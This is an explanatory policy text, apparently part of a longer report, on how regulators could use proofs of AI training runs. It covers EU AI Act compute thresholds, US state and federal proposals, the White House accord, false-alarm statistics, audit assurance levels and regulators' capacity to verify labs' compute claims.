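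## How could regulators rely on a proof of training?

A regulator can demand records and punish lies, which auditors in a voluntary scheme cannot do. Today's laws on frontier AI mostly require labs to report their own figures. A proof of training would let a regulator check those figures, but the law would have to give labs a reason to produce one and specify what happens when a proof fails.

### What the EU asks for now

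The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A lab must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. In the notice, the lab itself must supply the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

A lab usually knows early that a training run will cross the Act's compute threshold. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that large runs take considerable planning and that labs set aside the compute in advance. A lab that approved a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 March would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if the run ended in June.

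The duty to report applies to every lab whose model crosses the threshold, but the Commission relies on labs to count their compute honestly and report it. A lab that falsely claimed to have used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the law, but the Commission would receive nothing to check. The Commission can designate a model that a lab failed to report, but only if it finds out about the model. A proof of training would therefore be most useful from labs that claim to be just below the threshold, but the Act gives them no reason to submit one.

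Labs above the threshold have more use for evidence because they may argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must reject the argument if they don't substantiate it well enough. If a lab says its model is harmless because it wasn't trained on laboratory protocols, a verified data record could support the claim about the data, but the Commission would still have to test whether the model was harmless.

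The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. A verifier could check this summary against a dataset the lab had committed to. If the summary said that news articles made up 12% of the documents, the verifier could estimate the true share to within about two percentage points from a random sample of 1,000 documents. The lab would still have to show that it had trained on this dataset and no other.

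The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access, including to source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). A draft of the detailed procedure also listed the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. To repeat part of a training run, the experts would also need the records the lab kept during it.

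The Act's fines also affect how good a proof has to be. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Assume the Commission would impose the full fine and a lab caught hiding a run would lose what it gained. If the lab stood to gain €50 million, a chance of detection of about 8% would cancel the expected gain, so a fairly weak test could deter it. If the hidden model were worth €2 billion, the chance of detection would have to be about 77%.

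### Five ways to give a voluntary standard legal force

A law could name a proof-of-training standard and require every large lab to meet it. This would solve the free-rider problem among the labs it covered, but not with labs abroad. No lab could comply yet, so such a law would be premature.

A standard named in a regulation is also hard to change. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which analyzes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that US agencies have to give notice, invite comments and justify each change to a binding rule. If researchers found a way to defeat a test in March, labs might have to keep using it into the following year, unless the rule referred to a separate list of approved tests.

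**Presuming compliance.** The regulator could presume that a lab with a certificate meets a legal duty, while other labs would have to show compliance in their own way. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly gives labs a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed it. The code was easier to accept because it doesn't require a proof of training, but its uptake suggests that labs will join a voluntary scheme when the law behind it is compulsory.

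A presumption of compliance would attract few labs if an ordinary audit satisfied the same duty for less money. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a months-long audit would cost $1 million or more, which is probably less than the overhead of a full proof. The presumption should also be open to challenge, so that a certificate would not protect a lab after an employee revealed a hidden training run.

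**Limiting liability.** Legal protection of the kind Ball proposes mainly attracts labs that expect lawsuits. OpenAI's proposal has no blanket protection and would keep developers liable for severe harms. Under a law like that, a lab could still offer a proof in court as evidence that it had been careful, which would be a weaker reward than legal protection but less controversial.

A regulator that already requires an audit could accept a proof as evidence in place of some of the auditor's work. If a compute certificate saved a fifth of the work in a $1 million audit, the lab would save $200,000. That would pay for the proofs in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' cheapest audit several times over, but it wouldn't cover the cost of slower training. This option probably wouldn't persuade a reluctant lab to join, but a regulator could often adopt it without a new law, and would learn how well the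 tests work before relying on them for anything more serious.

A regulator could treat a lab's refusal to join as a reason to inspect it. Suppose an agency can inspect three of ten labs a year. If it chooses at random, each lab has a 30% chance of an inspection. If it inspects uncertified labs first, and six labs are certified, each of the other four has a 75% chance. Once seven labs have joined, the agency can inspect every outsider every year. The pressure to join therefore grows with membership, and even the first lab to join benefits because it avoids the 30% chance. The agency would still need to inspect some certified labs at random, since otherwise labs could use certification to avoid inspection.

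*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow, with a fair process for settling disputes. Many labs would currently have an adequate justification for not providing a proof of training, because no published method can prove a frontier run that uses reinforcement learning or a mixture-of-experts model. A regulator should not penalise a lab for lacking such a proof, but it could reasonably ask why the lab had not kept hashes and checkpoints.

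### US state and federal law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, and the law penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to prove their compute figures, but the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and prefer ones that outsiders can verify. A working proof of compute would make the current definition much easier for outsiders to verify.

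New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to SB 53, but Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. Evidence about training fits naturally in an audit, though a narrow audit could miss it. OpenAI's proposal, which draws on all three state laws, would have an auditor check each year that a lab follows its safety requirements, including its own framework. Khan objects that such an audit would not establish whether the lab's public report was complete or whether its redactions were justified. She suggests that labs also file a full, confidential version with a regulator. That filing could include a training record without exposing the lab's data mix to competitors.

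Other proposals rely on licensed private verifiers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI, the government's testing centre, would license organisations to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the company or penalise it. Fathom developed this approach, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verifiers should test the AI systems themselves and not merely confirm what developers say about them. Verifiers could use a proof of training to establish what they were testing, but they would still need to run the tests.

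| Law or proposal | Evidence about training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires the lab's own evidence and permits a proof | Labs must support their notifications and publish a data summary |
| California SB 53 | Ignores proofs for now | Whether the law applies depends on compute, but labs do the counting |
| New York RAISE Act | Ignores proofs | The main duties concern safety plans and incidents |
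| Illinois SB 315 | Permits it | Auditors could ask for training records from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Permits it | It uses the independent-verifier model, so the verifier could ask |
| California AB 1405 | Ignores it | It concerns the registration and conduct of AI auditors |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Permits it | Licensed verifiers could use it alongside their own tests |

None of the US measures requires a proof of training, and requiring one would achieve little before labs can produce it. The voluntary pilot that Connecticut authorised in May 2026 may be a better place to start. Under the pilot, the state sets safety goals, independent experts check products against them, and companies that pass can tell their customers. A lab could use it to test a simple compute certificate without risking a fine.

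Congress could also leave a gap in regulation by acting in the wrong order. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before federal evaluation methods existed, neither system would work for a time. A federal law that required proofs of training instead of audits would carry the same risk, and the gap could last for years.

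### The White House accord

The accord that six US companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is the closest thing to a common national framework. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. Each also promised to assign an internal team to check these controls, have an outsider assess them, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results.

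No law backs these promises. The government announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The listed subjects don't include data or compute, so a lab could keep every promise without having its training claims checked.

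On 3 December, officials and companies agreed that by 31 December each company would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, according to Reuters, the companies would have minimum internal standards for those controls, and their board committees would aim to have met to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there were minimum standards to audit against.

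The auditors may also differ widely in quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and one might hire the firm that had helped design its controls. The gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

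The accord could still lead regulators to rely on proof of training. Its signatories agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and they could choose a common training record as one of them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops. A later law could build on whatever auditors ask for in 2027, whether that is training records or only a description of each lab's controls.

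### When an honest lab fails

Suppose five labs each do eight large training runs a year, and the test wrongly fails an honest run 2% of the time. The chance that all 40 honest runs pass is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%. If every failure led to an automatic fine, the regulator would punish an innocent lab in most years. A looser tolerance would reduce false alarms but let more false records pass.

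How seriously to take a failure depends on how common cheating is. Suppose the test catches 90% of false records:

| Share of runs with false records | Failures that are genuine, after one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 54% | 98% |
| 1 in 200 | 18% | 91% |

If cheating is rare, most labs that fail one test are innocent. Requiring a lab to fail two tests makes a finding of cheating much more reliable, but this rule would catch only 81% of false records.

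The second test has to be independent of the first, and rerunning the same segment may not achieve that. If a chip made a silent error during the original run, the saved checkpoint contains the faulty result, and every correct rerun will produce a different one. The regulator should also examine the chip's error logs and test neighbouring segments. Even then, a lab that had falsified a single segment could look much like a lab with one faulty chip.

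A failed check should open an inquiry. The lab would have to preserve its records, explain the mismatch and allow further tests. The regulator would keep the matter confidential, because a false alarm might lead rivals to abandon their own limits, but only for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, so that rivals don't go on trusting a lab that cheated. The regulator would fine labs for proven false statements, destroying records or refusing to cooperate. The EU's procedure would suit this approach, since the Commission can evaluate a model first and has separate rules for proceedings that may end in a fine.

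### Stating what a certificate does not establish

A regulator could also give a certificate too much weight. A reader who sees "verified" may assume that someone has checked the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit supports. The table shows what each level means for claims about training:

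| Level | What the auditor relies on | Hidden training runs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of testing, plus the company's own statements | The auditor would miss them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | The auditor would still miss them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models, training data and detailed compute records | The auditor could find major ones if the compute records were good enough | Several million dollars a year |
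| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | The auditor could find even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At both levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An auditor at AAL-3 mostly drops this assumption but could still miss tampered chips or sabotaged monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where one side would expect the other to exploit any weakness.

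Proof of training first appears at AAL-3, as an example of the records an auditor would use. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggested that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if large investments began soon, and AAL-4 by late 2027. These dates look optimistic next to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of mid-2029 for a proof of concept, so the first AAL-3 audits would probably have to use ordinary logs and replayed segments.

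The levels describe an audit of a company, and a proof of training usually covers one run. A lab could have mathematically strong evidence for its best-known model while its auditor took its word about everything else. The certificate should rate the two separately. For an invented model, it might read:

> The lab trained Model A with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under version 2 of the counting rules. We reran three of the 18 segments, and all three passed. We audited the company at AAL-1 and did not check whether it did other training runs. We did not assess whether Model A is safe.

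A certificate also needs an expiry condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the lab continued to train Model A with 2 × 10²³ FLOP a month, the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the third month. The certificate would still be true of the original file, but a regulator that relied on it would be wrong about the model in use.

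### The regulator's staff and computers

Replaying training runs would require far more computing power than most regulators have. Retraining three of the 18 segments of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator with 1,000 H100s, working at 40% of peak speed, would need about 48 days. Checking 40 such runs a year would take more than five clusters of that size, and runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as long. Zero-knowledge proofs would move most of this work to the lab, leaving the regulator to check small files. The regulator would still need a few people who understood the proofs well enough to notice a flaw.

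A strict law can be weak if the regulator is short of staff. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block them, and a lab could release its model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind labs only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with the evaluations.

Suppose CAISI could complete 12 evaluations a year, and five labs each updated their models 50 times a year. If every update counted as a release, CAISI could evaluate about 5% of them. Training records with a verified figure for the compute used in each update would let CAISI choose the 12 with the most new training and skip minor fixes, though a small update can also introduce a dangerous ability.

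Governments could instead license private verifiers, as the Great American AI Act would. This would bring in more people, but the government would have to supervise the verifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to revoke a verifier's accreditation. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent. That seems right for checking compute, because the task is narrow and the same team could check every lab. But testing models for biological or cyber risks requires a much wider range of specialists.

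### Is compute worth proving?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that compute is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more capable models. If methods became twice as efficient every year, matching a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take only 5 × 10²⁴ two years later, which is below the EU's threshold. Distillation has a similar effect if the rules don't count the teacher model's compute. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could also be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on ordinary text.

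For these reasons, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is better treated as a way to select models that deserve a closer look than as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Regulators can apply it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. It also spares most small developers, since the European Commission estimates that reaching it costs tens of millions. The AI Act also allows for mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and a lab above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

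A threshold based on ability would avoid some of these problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, regardless of how much compute they used. This definition keeps pace with better training methods, but a regulator could apply it only after testing the model. A lab that used its models internally might never submit them for testing. It would find its compute harder to hide, because compute leaves traces in chip orders and power use.

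Given this objection, a regulator should use a compute proof only to determine whether the threshold applies to a model. The regulator would still have to test the model before deciding whether the lab could release it.
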